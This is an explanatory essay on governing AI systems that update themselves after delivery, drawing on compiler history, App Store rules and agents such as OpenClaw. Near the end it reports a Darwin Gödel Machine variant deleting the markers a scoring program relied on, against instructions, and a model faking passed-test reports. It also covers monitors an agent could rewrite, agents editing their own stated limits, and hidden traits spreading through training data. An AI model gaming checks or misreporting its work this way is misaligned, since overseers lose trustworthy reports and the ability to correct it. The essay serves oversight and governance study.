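# Governing AI systems that ship with the tools that produced them

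## What a generator is, what an artifact is, and what changes when both are shipped

A generator is a tool or process that produces a working system, and an artifact is the system it produces. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run, is a generator, and the application is its artifact. The pipeline that trains an AI model is also a generator, with the trained model as its artifact. Normally the generator stays with its maker, so testers, regulators and customers deal only with the artifact. For example, a software company does not ship its build servers with an application, and an AI company does not ship its training cluster with a chatbot.

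Some AI systems now ship with a generator that can keep changing the system's memory, code or weights after delivery. Tests done before delivery therefore cover only the system's starting state, and the customer may be using a changed version within a day. How much this matters depends on what the generator can change, and above all on whether it can change itself.

### The ordinary case

A current AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and the weights largely determine the model's output for a given input. During training, an algorithm measures the error in the model's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this over an enormous number of examples. The first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according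 to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Further training then fits the model to particular uses. When someone asks the model a question, the computer reads the weights but does not change them.

A model alone is of little use to a customer. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents looking for a clear boundary between model and system, then proposed their own. They define a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including at least an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

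Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It matters most in an agent, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as an AI that plans towards goals and carries out multi-step tasks, such as creating files or acting on the web, with little or no human oversight. An agent's harness holds its standing instructions, its memory, and the code that runs outside tools when the model calls them. *SIA* (2026) defines the harness as the fixed code in an agent, although the paper describes a system that updates both the harness and the model's weights. A system can therefore change considerably even when its model stays the same.

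The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sums up the usual life of a model in four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The last two steps depend on freezing, because it ensures that the model a government institute tests for dangerous capabilities is the same one that users receive. Companies update their models by collecting feedback, training a new version, testing it and releasing it, so learning and use happen at different times and in different places.

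### Fixed and editable generators

A little notation makes the differences easier to see. Let A stand for the whole deployed system, model and harness together, and G for the generator. In the ordinary case

A = G(code, data, seed)

where the seed is the number that starts off the random choices in training. The generator runs, A comes out, and G plays no further part. Anyone who kept the three inputs could in principle run G again and get the same A, though on large clusters small rounding differences tend to spoil an exact repeat.

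Now put G inside the product. The system changes step by step, and t counts the steps:

A(t+1) = G(A(t), experience)

Experience is everything the system has encountered since the last step, including inputs, its own outputs, people's corrections and the outcomes. Several research groups use nearly the same formula. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) defines a self-evolving strategy as a function that takes the current agent, a record of what it did and the feedback on it, and returns a new agent. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) splits the agent's state into its weights and everything else that persists, and lets an update change either or both. It also notes that in deployment a user gives a task once and feedback once, so the agent cannot retry the task until it gets it right, as it could in a training environment.

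After two updates, the system is A(2) = G(G(A(0), Monday), Tuesday), so Tuesday's experience acts on a system that Monday's has already changed. Two copies that ship identical will usually differ after their first update if their experience on Monday differed. To rebuild the version in use on day 90, an investigator needs A(0) and all ninety days of experience in the right order.

In that formula G is the same at every step, which makes it a fixed generator. An editable generator is one that the system can change as well:

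(A(t+1), G(t+1)) = G(t)(A(t), G(t), experience)

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, treat this as the general case. In their version, parts of the update function belong to the state it updates.

Two research systems, neither of them a product, provide the clearest examples. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent produces altered copies of its own code, tests them on programming tasks and keeps the successful ones as starting points for more. The agent cannot edit the handwritten procedure that reads the past results and the current code and issues the instruction saying what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) moved that step into the code that the agent may edit. Hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics tasks went on to produce better agents for grading olympiad mathematics, and nearly all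 of the benefit came from the transferred improvement procedure rather than the transferred task-solving code. Even so, the language model inside stayed frozen, the tests stayed fixed, and in the main experiments so did the rule for choosing which copy to build on. A description of a generator as "editable" therefore needs to specify which parts can be edited.

The boundary can also move without anyone intending it. Tallam (2026) observes in *Layered Mutability* that editing an agent's self-description changes an instruction, whereas editing its weights changes what interprets instructions. Many systems use the model itself to judge which examples it should learn from, so every round of training shifts the judge a little. Lin and colleagues hold that such a model does not modify its own judging mechanism, but this seems too neat, because the judge is the model. A generator that relies on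 the model's judgement is therefore partly editable, even if nobody can touch its code.

### Four ingredients

Take an assistant that reads supplier invoices for an accounts department. It picks out the supplier, the amount and the tax, and proposes an account to charge; a clerk accepts the entry or corrects it. To remake itself after delivery, the assistant needs four things:

- a part that can change, such as its weights, its stored notes or its code
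- something that changes it, say a training script that runs every night
- a signal of what counts as better, here the clerks' corrections
- a path that puts the result into service, so that the next morning's invoices go to the new version

The loop breaks if any of these is missing. If the weights and notes are read-only, the script can't save its changes. Without a script, corrections pile up in a log until the vendor collects them, as in the ordinary case. Without a path into service, a new version appears in a folder each night, but the old one keeps reading invoices. *Autogenesis* (2026), a protocol for agents that change themselves, separates the last two stages. It records an accepted version in one step, and treats publishing that version and connecting it to the programs that will use it as distinct events. The gap between the two stages is the natural place for human sign-off.

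If the signal is removed instead, the assistant can still change, but without direction. For example, it may store every conversation in memory without getting any better. Lin and colleagues exclude such systems. They count an agent as self-evolving only if some signal steers its changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent decides on them without step-by-step human approval. That scope is sensible for a study of self-improvement, but it is too narrow for someone relying on a test result, because undirected change also moves the system away from the version that passed.

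The condition about human approval is also open to dispute. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) allows for people approving the updates that a system generates. This wider reading is probably better for governance, because a generator that needs human approval is still inside the product, and a busy clerk may start approving updates without reading them.

The part that can change needs the closest examination because it limits everything else. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) calls the component that makes changes the "optimiser" and describes it partly by its search space, the set of configurations it may try. If a nightly script can rewrite only a table of supplier names, a tester might cover much of its small search space, but no tester will cover the space of a script that can adjust every weight in the model.

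### One assistant, 200 customers

Suppose a vendor sells the invoice assistant to 200 companies, and an outside assessor tests it before the first delivery.

If the vendor ships the artifact frozen, every customer runs the version that the assessor tested. Its strengths and faults stay the same, so a clerk who corrects the same supplier's tax code every Monday will still be correcting it in three months.

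The vendor might instead keep the generator on its own premises and issue an update every thirty days. For each update, the vendor collects corrections from customers, trains a new version, tests it and sends it to all 200. By day 90 there have been four versions, including the original. The assessor saw only the original, but each version existed at the vendor's premises before any customer used it, so an assessor could test them all.

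Now suppose the vendor ships the training script too. Every night, at every site, the script updates the assistant with the day's corrections and deploys the result. Ninety updates at each of 200 sites produce 18,000 versions besides the original, or fewer if some sites have days without corrections. The assessment covered only the original. Testing the rest at one working day per version would take a single assessor about eighty years, and each version is in use for a day. The versions also differ between sites, because a hospital and a building firm receive different invoices, and a clerk's repeated mistakes are trained into that site's version.

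If the generator is fixed, the same script made all of those 18,000 versions. The assessor can read it, feed it wrong or malicious corrections, and see how far it moves the assistant in a night. But if the assistant is also allowed to edit the script, for instance by loosening the check that a new version has to pass, there may be 200 different scripts by day 90. The assessor would learn little about any of them by testing the original.

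Vendors still have reasons to ship a generator. In an example from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a coding assistant whose training ended in January does not know about software libraries released in March, and it repeats a mistake on a customer's code however often the customer corrects it. In factories, keeping all the sensor data and repeatedly retraining on it is often infeasible. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of Bosch maintenance data on 25 product configurations. Methods that learned from new data while preserving what earlier data had taught cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. The study explains the demand for updating without starting over, though it does not show that the learning has to happen inside the delivered product. Suppliers have responded to this demand. Automation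 World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announces a learning feature for changing production environments from MVTec, a maker of machine-vision software.

### Cases near the line

A chatbot that picks up a project's name early in a conversation and uses it ten turns later has, in a sense, learned something. Its weights have not changed, but it draws on the growing text of the conversation for each reply. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues count this as the lowest of three levels of continual learning, below stored memory and changed weights. In *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, Jiang (2026) excludes it because the change does not outlast the episode. Jiang's definition is more useful for deciding whether a test still applies, because the tested version returns automatically when the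 session closes. This argument weakens as sessions lengthen. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite evidence that both abilities and safeguards can erode over a long conversation, and an agent that works for three weeks in one session is hard to distinguish from an agent with a memory.

If a clerk tells the invoice assistant to charge a certain supplier to travel, and the assistant looks that up next time, the clerk has changed a setting that outlasts the session. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* counts a stored record only when it is part of a process of updating and reuse. A file of such notes qualifies once the assistant writes the notes itself, revises them according to how well they worked, and acts on the revisions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would exclude even that, reserving the term "continual learning" for changes to weights, because a bad document is easy to delete and a bad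 pattern in the weights is not. That difference is a good reason to treat the two differently, but not to ignore the notes, which can alter what the assistant does just as surely.

A spam filter that retrains on its user's "junk" and "not junk" clicks has all four ingredients, and few would dispute that it counts. Its generator is fixed and its reach is small, because it can only change how it sorts mail.

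A vendor's monthly update does not count, because the generator stays with the vendor and a person decides to release the result. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new releases for much the same reason, and they also exclude one-off training that a user starts. But the vendor could automate the whole process with a pipeline that collects corrections every night, trains, runs a standard test and sends the new version to all 200 customers. That generator runs on the vendor's own computers, so it is not packaged in the strict sense, but the customer's position is close to that of a customer whose assistant updates itself. The remaining difference is that the vendor has a copy of every version and only one new version a day to deal with, whereas packaged generators would produce 200.

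So the distinction is a matter of degree. Systems differ in how much of them can change, how long a change lasts, how often changes happen, how far copies diverge, and whether a person reviews a change before it is used. The spam filter changes often but can do very little. An agent that can rewrite its own training script unsupervised is at the extreme in almost all of these respects.

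## What compilers and app stores teach about products that contain their own tools

Programmers shipped products that contained compilers long before anyone shipped a self-updating AI system, and they worried early about tools that had helped to make themselves. Several of their safeguards could also work for AI systems, but others depend on source code that a person can read, which trained models lack.

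### A defect that appears in no source code

In his prize lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in three stages how a compiler could hide a back door.

He began with an old programming puzzle, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such programs exist, and they can include any amount of extra material, which they also copy.

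The next stage shows that a compiler can contain a fact that is missing from its source code. Unix's C compiler was itself written in C, so each version compiled the source of the next. Suppose a programmer wants to add a new symbol, \v, to the language for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler does not recognise \v, so the programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The programmer can then replace the 11 with \v in the source, because the installed compiler can now translate \v. Each later version gets the number from the compiled version before it, although the number no longer appears in the source. Thompson thought this was as close to a learning program as anything he had seen.

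Finally, Thompson changed the compiler so that whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added a password of his own that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. After compiling and installing this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. Every compiler built from the clean source would still contain them and would add his password to every login program it compiled. In the notation used earlier, G(t+1) = G(t)(source of G), and a property of G(t) can reach G(t+1) without appearing in the source.

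Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code, and that the same trick could be hidden even better in an assembler or processor microcode. Accounts differ on whether the people he tried it on ever found out. According to Schneier, in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, they never noticed, because the compiler had also rigged the tool they would have used to inspect the compiled program. But according to thaliaarchi's personal notes, *Trusting Trust*, a bug in the back door made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. Someone in another department noticed the growth and rebuilt the compiler from assembly code, which accidentally stopped the back door from being passed on.

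### Diverse double-compiling

For years, security specialists regarded the attack as unanswerable. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave a practical defence. Suppose an investigator has the source code of a compiler, s, and a compiled compiler, A, that supposedly came from it. Recompiling s with A proves nothing, because a corrupted A would reproduce its own corruption. Wheeler therefore brings in a second compiler, T, from a different maker:

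1. Compile s with T. Call the result B1.
2. Compile s again, this time with B1. Call the result B2.
3. Compare B2 with A, bit for bit.

B1 will not look like A, because T generates different machine instructions. But B1 should behave as s specifies, and so should A if it has not been tampered with. Two compilers that behave identically will produce identical output from the same source, so B2 should match A exactly. If A contains a back door that is missing from s, B2 will lack it and the files will differ. Wheeler proved this formally and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including GCC, the GNU project's large and widely used compiler, and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

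The method places few requirements on T. It can be slow, and it can even have a back door, as long as nothing in it interferes with compiling s. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways. The other requirements are harder to meet. The investigator needs the complete source and the original settings, and if an older compiler built A, that compiler's source too. Compilation must also be deterministic, since even a date stamped into the file can spoil the comparison.

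The computer that runs the check and the program that compares the files must also be trustworthy. Gadi Evron (2009), a security researcher, argued in a mailing-list exchange with Wheeler that the chain of trust extends beyond the compiler until somebody takes something on faith. Wheeler replied that "compiler" can be defined to include those other components. That widens the check, but the check still needs a trusted starting point. Even then, a match shows only that A corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source to find out whether it is harmless.

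### "Generator" is a role

The compiler in Thompson's lecture was both a tool and a product of itself. A result from the theory of programming languages shows how general this is. It concerns three kinds of program. A compiler translates a program once, in advance. An interpreter, I, carries out the instructions of a program P directly, so that I(P, data) gives the result of running P on that data. A specialiser, S, takes a two-input program, together with the value of one input, and returns a program that needs only the other. For example, given a program that raises x to the power n and the value n = 3, a specialiser could return a program that computes x · x · x.

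In 1971 the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura saw what happens when the program to be specialised is an interpreter. The equations that grew out of this idea are known as the Futamura projections:

S(I, P) = a compiled version of P

S(S, I) = a compiler

S(S, S) = a compiler generator

In the top line, S fixes the interpreter's first input at P. The result is a program that accepts P's data and gives P's results without needing the interpreter, as a compiled program does. In the middle line, S fixes the first input of a copy of itself at I. The result accepts any program P and returns S(I, P), so it is a compiler. By the same reasoning, the bottom line produces a program that accepts any interpreter and returns a compiler for that interpreter's language. If this program receives S instead of an interpreter, it returns S(S, S), an exact copy of itself, much like the program in Thompson's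 puzzle.

The same program S is the generator in the top line, and both generator and input in the other two. An inspector who searched a product for a compiler might find only an interpreter and a specialiser, and wrongly conclude that the product could not make one. Similarly, a language model is an artifact when it leaves the training pipeline and becomes a generator when an agent uses it to rewrite the agent's own source code. Regulating what a component is allowed to act on therefore makes more sense than listing which components count as generators.

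Interpreters make such rules harder to write because they run data as code. A product that contains one can gain a new function by receiving a text file, without any change to its own compiled code.

### Products that ship with a compiler

Lisp, which dates from the late 1950s, and Smalltalk, from the 1970s, took packaged generators further than most commercial software has since. Many Lisp and Smalltalk systems are stored as an image, a snapshot of the computer's working memory that holds the program, its data and the compiler together. A user can redefine part of a running program, save the image and resume from it later. In Smalltalk the compiler is ordinary Smalltalk code inside the image, so the user can change it too, which makes it an editable generator. After a year of such changes, an image may be very hard to rebuild from its original files. Smalltalk systems keep a log of code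 changes for this reason, though the log does not record every change to the data. Some Lisp vendors, including the maker of Allegro Common Lisp, let developers choose whether to include the compiler in a finished application.

Most people use a packaged generator every day without knowing it, because web browsers contain a compiler. A browser begins by interpreting the JavaScript programs in a web page. It counts how often each function runs and compiles the busy ones into machine instructions while the program runs, which is called just-in-time compilation. If a function has only ever received whole numbers, the browser may compile a fast version that handles nothing else, on the assumption that this will continue. That version checks its input first. If it receives text, the check fails and the browser returns to a slower version that can handle it.

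A just-in-time compiler is a fixed generator with a built-in rollback, and nobody approves its changes one by one. This is acceptable because its output has a clear standard. The compiled function must give the same results as the interpreted one, only faster. Just-in-time compilers do have bugs, some of them serious security holes, but an engineer can demonstrate a bug by running both versions and comparing the results. That comparison doesn't work for the invoice assistant, because its nightly update is meant to change its answers.

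Just-in-time compilers also conflict with a common security rule that a page, or block, of memory may be writable or executable, but not both at once. The rule guards against a classic attack in which an intruder sends a program more data than it expects, hides instructions in the excess, and tricks the processor into running them. The operating system OpenBSD adopted the rule in 2003, and other systems have similar ones. A just-in-time compiler has to write instructions and then run them, so a typical one writes them to a page that is not executable, then asks the system to make the page executable and no longer writable.

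The rule forces a pause between making code and running it, but it does not require anyone to inspect the code during the pause. It also covers only machine instructions. The processor reads a model's weights as data and never executes them, so a system could retrain itself every night without breaking the rule.

### Apple's rule against apps that change themselves

Apple reviews iPhone apps before admitting them to its App Store, and the review would be of little use if an app could later change what it does. Guideline 2.5.2 in Apple's *App Review Guidelines* therefore bars apps that "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality". Apps that teach programming have a limited exception, if users can see and edit all the source code the app provides. The developer licence is more permissive and allows an app to download interpreted code that does not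 change the app's primary purpose, according to the clause quoted in 9to5Mac's *Apple steps up crackdown on vibe coding apps*. Apps may also display web pages and run their JavaScript, generally through Apple's own browser software.

In 2026 Apple applied the guideline to "vibe coding" apps, in which the user describes an app in plain language and an AI model writes it and shows a preview. MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Apple was holding back updates to two of them, Replit and Vibecode. Replit showed its previews in a web window inside its own app. Apple reportedly expected to approve Replit's update if the previews opened in a separate browser, and would probably approve Vibecode's if it stopped generating software for Apple devices. The change for Replit follows fairly directly from the guideline, since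 it moves the new code out of the app that Apple reviewed. The change for Vibecode is harder to derive from a rule about apps that alter themselves or others, because it limits what the tool may produce, wherever that software runs.

A third app, called Anything, fared worse. It launched on the iPhone in November 2025, and Apple began blocking its updates the following month. 9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps* reports that, according to the developers, they tried four technical fixes and Apple rejected them all. One proposal moved the previews into a web browser, much as Apple reportedly wanted from Replit. Apple turned it down and removed the app on 26 March, then reinstated it and removed it again within days. Gadget Hacks' *Replit iPhone App Update Arrives After 4-Month App Store Review Issue*, citing TechCrunch, reports that before the second removal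 Apple told the company it could not market itself as an app maker.

Replit's dispute with Apple ended on 15 May, when Replit released its first iPhone update in four months. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, had called Apple's account of the violation a "total lie" and said he was willing to go to court, according to iClarified's *Replit Resolves App Store Dispute With Apple, Releases Agent 4 for iPhone* (2026). AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026) noted that neither company said whether the previews had changed.

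Gadget Hacks infers from the approvals that an iPhone app may write and edit new software but may not run that software inside itself. That line would be sensible, and it fits Lovable, a competitor that sent its output to the browser from the start and had no such delay, but it does not explain why Apple rejected Anything's browser previews. The developer and blogger Michael Tsai asked why, if the rule is so old, Apple blocked updates to apps it had already approved. *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) also quotes reporting that Vercel's v0, a similar product, escaped the restrictions, and that Apple stood to lose revenue from software made outside its store. Apple denied having any rule specifically against vibe coding and said it had stayed in contact with the developer about the violations. Whatever its motives, Apple left developers to work out the boundary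 from rejections.

On 16 October Apple revised the guidelines again. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) describes a new guideline, 2.5.19, against apps that behave one way during review and another way after approval. Apple did not list 2.5.2 among the changes. A WIRED investigation found a network of more than 400 websites and apps that could produce explicit fake images from users' photos. Many posed as everyday services such as language lessons or workout coaching. After each download the app contacted a server, which controlled whether that user saw the innocent version or the explicit one. Tsai (2026), in *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, argues that Apple's reviewers cannot prevent this kind of switch and can only punish it afterwards. He seems to be right about apps like these, since a reviewer sees only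 the version the server sends.

The guideline also has a gap for learning, because it restricts code, and model weights are not code in the usual sense. Since 2019, Apple's machine-learning software, Core ML, has let apps retrain certain models on the phone with the user's data. An app that adjusts its own model may therefore be using a feature Apple supplies, even though it would risk removal for generating a new screen for itself.

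### Licences for output that contains part of the tool

Some generators copy parts of their own code into what they produce, so the tool's licence may also cover the product. GNU Bison is a free program that reads the grammar of a language and writes a parser, the part of a program that works out the structure of its input. Much of each parser is a standard skeleton that Bison copies from its own files. Bison's licence, the GNU General Public License, requires anyone who distributes a program containing the licensed code to offer the whole program's source on the same terms. Before version 1.24, people could therefore use Bison's parsers only in free software. A special exception now lets them distribute a program containing the skeleton on any terms, unless the program is itself a parser generator that uses the skeleton.

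Programs compiled with GCC usually contain small routines from GCC's runtime library, which also have a licence exception that depends on how the developer compiled the program. The developer may choose any licence for the program after compiling it with GCC alone, with GCC and other software under compatible licences, or without any part of GCC. A developer who inserts a proprietary optimisation step into GCC loses this permission, even if the finished program contains the same library routines.

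Neither exception covers the tool itself. A company that ships Bison or GCC inside its product has to meet the full licence for that part. A vendor of self-updating AI needs to make a similar distinction in its contracts between the tool and its output. The customer might own every nightly version of the invoice assistant but have no right to use the training script to build a rival one. The GCC case also shows that terms based on how something was made are enforceable only if someone keeps records of how it was made.

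### What carries over to trained models

Wheeler's check does not work for models. The nearest thing a model has to source code is its training data, together with the training program and its settings. An investigator who retrained the model with different software would get different weights even if nobody had tampered with anything, because rounding differences alone can change the result, so a mismatch would not prove tampering. Wheeler could rely on two untampered compilers to interpret a C program the same way, but no standard defines what a model should learn from a set of examples. Repeating the training exactly on the original software would avoid the mismatch, but it would show only that the weights came from the stated data. Nobody can read trillions of words to check that the data are harmless, and the weights are just a very long list of numbers.

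Thompson's warning does apply to AI models, perhaps more strongly than to compilers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a language model prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences and trained a second model on them. The second model also came to prefer owls more, although the numbers had no visible connection with them. The preference passed through data that looked clean, much as Thompson's back door passed through clean source code. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, which gives some support to Wheeler's reliance on a second, independent tool. It is also a reason for concern about any system that writes or selects its own training examples, because the teacher and the student are then the same model.

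The pause between writing code and running it also applies to the invoice assistant. Its script could save each night's weights where the live system cannot load them, and a separate program could test them before moving them into service. The Autogenesis protocol similarly separates accepting a version from publishing it. The memory rule alone would not be enough, because a faulty update can still go live after the pause if no test catches it. The vendor can also leave the original frozen model on the customer's machine, ready to take over, just as the browser keeps its slower version available. But a failure in the assistant is harder to detect. The browser switches back because its check fails at once, while a clerk may need weeks to notice that the assistant has started charging hotel bills to the wrong account.

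Bit-for-bit comparison still has one modest use. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file, can confirm that the deployed weights are the ones the assessor tested. This is very valuable for a frozen model. But the hash of the assistant that retrains every night will stop matching after the first update, and the mismatch can't distinguish an update that fixed one supplier's tax code from one that damaged the handling of all the others.

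## Agents that rewrite their own memory, instructions and code

An agent whose model stays frozen can still rewrite its harness, which is partly text for the model to read and partly program code. The agent in OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people use through WhatsApp, Slack and other chat services, rewrites several of its own text files by default. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an add-on that lets the agent rewrite OpenClaw's source code too.

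### From saved notes to source code

The layers of OpenClaw differ in what sets off a change and in how soon the change matters:

| Layer | What sets off a change | What the agent writes | When it takes effect | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory files | The model judges a fact or decision worth keeping | Daily notes, long-term notes, a profile of the user | Next session | Yes, plain text |
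| Self-description | A standing instruction to keep it current | Identity, tone and boundaries | Next session | Yes, plain text |
| Learned skills | Hard multi-step work, a correction or a background review | A procedure, sometimes with scripts | Next turn | Yes, with earlier versions |
| Standing prompt | The model learns something about its environment | Notes inside the instruction file | Next session | Yes, plain text |
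| Source code, through MOSS | A batch of failed conversations | A change to the program | After the user agrees and the program restarts | Yes, for a programmer |

OpenClaw's *Default AGENTS.md*, a template for the agent's standing instructions, has the agent start every session by reading its self-description, its profile of the user, its notes from today and yesterday, and a long-term memory file if there is one. The model itself remembers nothing from earlier sessions, so all continuity comes from these files. A note that the user prefers morning flights can therefore affect every later booking. The owner can easily delete the note, but has to notice it first.

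The self-description, a file called SOUL.md, sets out the agent's identity, tone and boundaries. The template has two rules about editing it, "Keep it current" and "If you change SOUL.md, tell the user." The agent can therefore rewrite its own stated limits without permission, and the user learns of the change only if the model follows the second rule.

Under the same template, the agent keeps notes about its environment in a section of AGENTS.md, which also holds these rules. An agent that can write to one section of a file can normally write to the others, including those on what to remember and what to report, so the file is part of an editable generator.

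### Skills that an agent writes for itself

A skill is a written procedure for one kind of task, which the agent loads when it needs it. According to OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, the agent saves a skill after difficult work and corrects any learned skill that has misled it. A background review then looks for lessons that the agent missed. According to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, the review becomes due after ten model steps in a conversation and normally waits for 30 seconds of inactivity. The same model then receives the conversation again, with an added instruction to review it, and may make at most one change. Most reviews change nothing, and any change needs evidence, such as a correction from the user, a method that worked after trial and error, or a skill with a wrong step.

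None of this needs approval by default, but OpenClaw saves the previous version before each change and keeps the latest ten versions of each skill. It refuses a change if a security scan finds something critical, such as a password. It archives skills that nobody has used for 30 days. Once a day, a model shortens one overlong skill, and a separate model call checks that no rule has disappeared or become weaker.

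The owner can reverse a change by typing "undo". Notices of background changes appear in OpenClaw's control panel, but chat channels get them only if the owner turns them on, and Slack never gets them. By default, someone who talks to the agent only through WhatsApp would get no notice that it had rewritten a procedure.

This part of OpenClaw is close to a fixed generator. Its code determines when a review runs, which tools the review can use and how many changes it can make. The review cannot alter skills that people wrote by hand. However, it reuses the conversation's prompt, including the list of learned skills, so earlier lessons can influence which new ones the model accepts. The owner also has to keep the agent from accessing the settings, because a single command changes the learning mode.

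OpenClaw's developers were more cautious at first, and recommended starting with human approval of changes while the feature was experimental. In its June 2026 *Skill Workshop* announcement, OpenClaw promised that each skill created this way would begin as an inactive proposal. The developers reasoned that a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can spoil later work. In an earlier version of *Self-learning*, background learning was also off by default.

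According to an independent guide, also called *Skill Workshop*, automatic learning was the default by version 2026.10.4, and the background review edited skills directly without saving the previous version. A test release on 15 October removed proposals and introduced saved versions with undo. Its upgrade tool switched off background learning for owners who had chosen to approve changes. The current documentation again describes a way to approve changes, as an optional draft mode. In about four months, the default went from asking owners before a change to letting them undo it afterwards. The argument from June still applies, because undo helps only with mistakes that somebody notices.

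Hermes Agent, a similar assistant from the AI company Nous Research, has wider permissions. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, the agent can modify or delete any skill, both during a task and in a review afterwards, and by default it doesn't need approval. The owner can turn on a setting that holds each change until they accept it, and a similar setting covers memory. Some owners also connect Hermes to a folder of skills shared by several AI tools. If Hermes has permission to write there, it can edit those skills too, so what it learns from its own work can change how the other tools behave.

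### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

Researchers had already gone beyond text files in 2025. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, gave an agent tools for opening and overwriting files and running commands, then had it improve its own Python code. After each round they tested the new version, and the best version so far made the next edit. They measured "best" with a utility score:

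U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Score is the benchmark result, from 0 to 1. Cost and time are measured per problem, and each fraction is capped at 1. Running out of time halved the utility.

Over 15 rounds costing about $7,000, the agent's success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 17% to 53%. The agent built itself tools for editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and a tool for finding where a program defines a name. The success rate fell from 44% to 27% in round 13, then reached 53% in round 14. As Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge, the five-minute limit may have held down the starting score, and much of the early gain came from faster and cheaper editing. The agent barely improved on mathematics and science questions, where the underlying models were already strong.

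This generator was largely editable. The agent that did the tasks also did the editing, so a better editor could produce a still better one. A second model checked on the agent every 30 seconds and could stop it, but the agent could also rewrite this overseer's code. The models' weights stayed fixed, as did the outer loop that tested versions and picked the next editor.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its missing markers

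A Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are not feasible, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested changes instead. They also kept every version that could still edit code, not just the best one. When choosing which version to modify next, they favoured those with high scores and few descendants, but any version could be chosen, so one that scored worse than its parent could still lead to a better one. The score dropped twice along the line of versions that led to the best final agent.

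After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. The gains carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the original agent solved 19% of tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. When the original agent made all the edits in a comparison run, progress tapered off early. This is fairly good evidence that improving the agent that makes the edits matters, at least in coding, where doing the task and improving the agent take the same skill.

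The agents could not change the archive, the selection rule or the handwritten step that chose what to improve. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless presented the system in 2025 as having no need for a fixed, handcrafted "meta-agent". *Hyperagents*, which has the same lead author, calls the handwritten step a bottleneck, which seems more accurate.

In a separate experiment, one variant beat its test without solving the problem. The model inside the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes made up a tool's report without running the tool. In one example, its output listed six tests as passed when it had run none. The researchers set the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce these false reports. The harness added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran, so markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating a report. A hidden scoring program looked for these markers and awarded up to two points,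 the second of which depended on whether the agent used its tools.

One variant reached the maximum score after only two rounds of changes. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the scoring program had nothing to find. Another variant scored 1.67 without cheating. Agents gamed the score more often when they could see the scoring program.

The edit's comment was "Use structured format instead of text markers", which a busy reviewer might take for routine tidying. A fixed test gives little protection when the system being tested controls what the test measures. Here, the agent could not edit the scoring program, but it could edit the code that supplied the program's evidence.

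### What followed in 2026

Scores around 50% on SWE-bench Verified are now low. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* lists Live-SWE-agent at 75.4%, compared with 70.6% without the tools it makes for itself. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-agent rewrites its tools while it runs, so a change can help with its current task.

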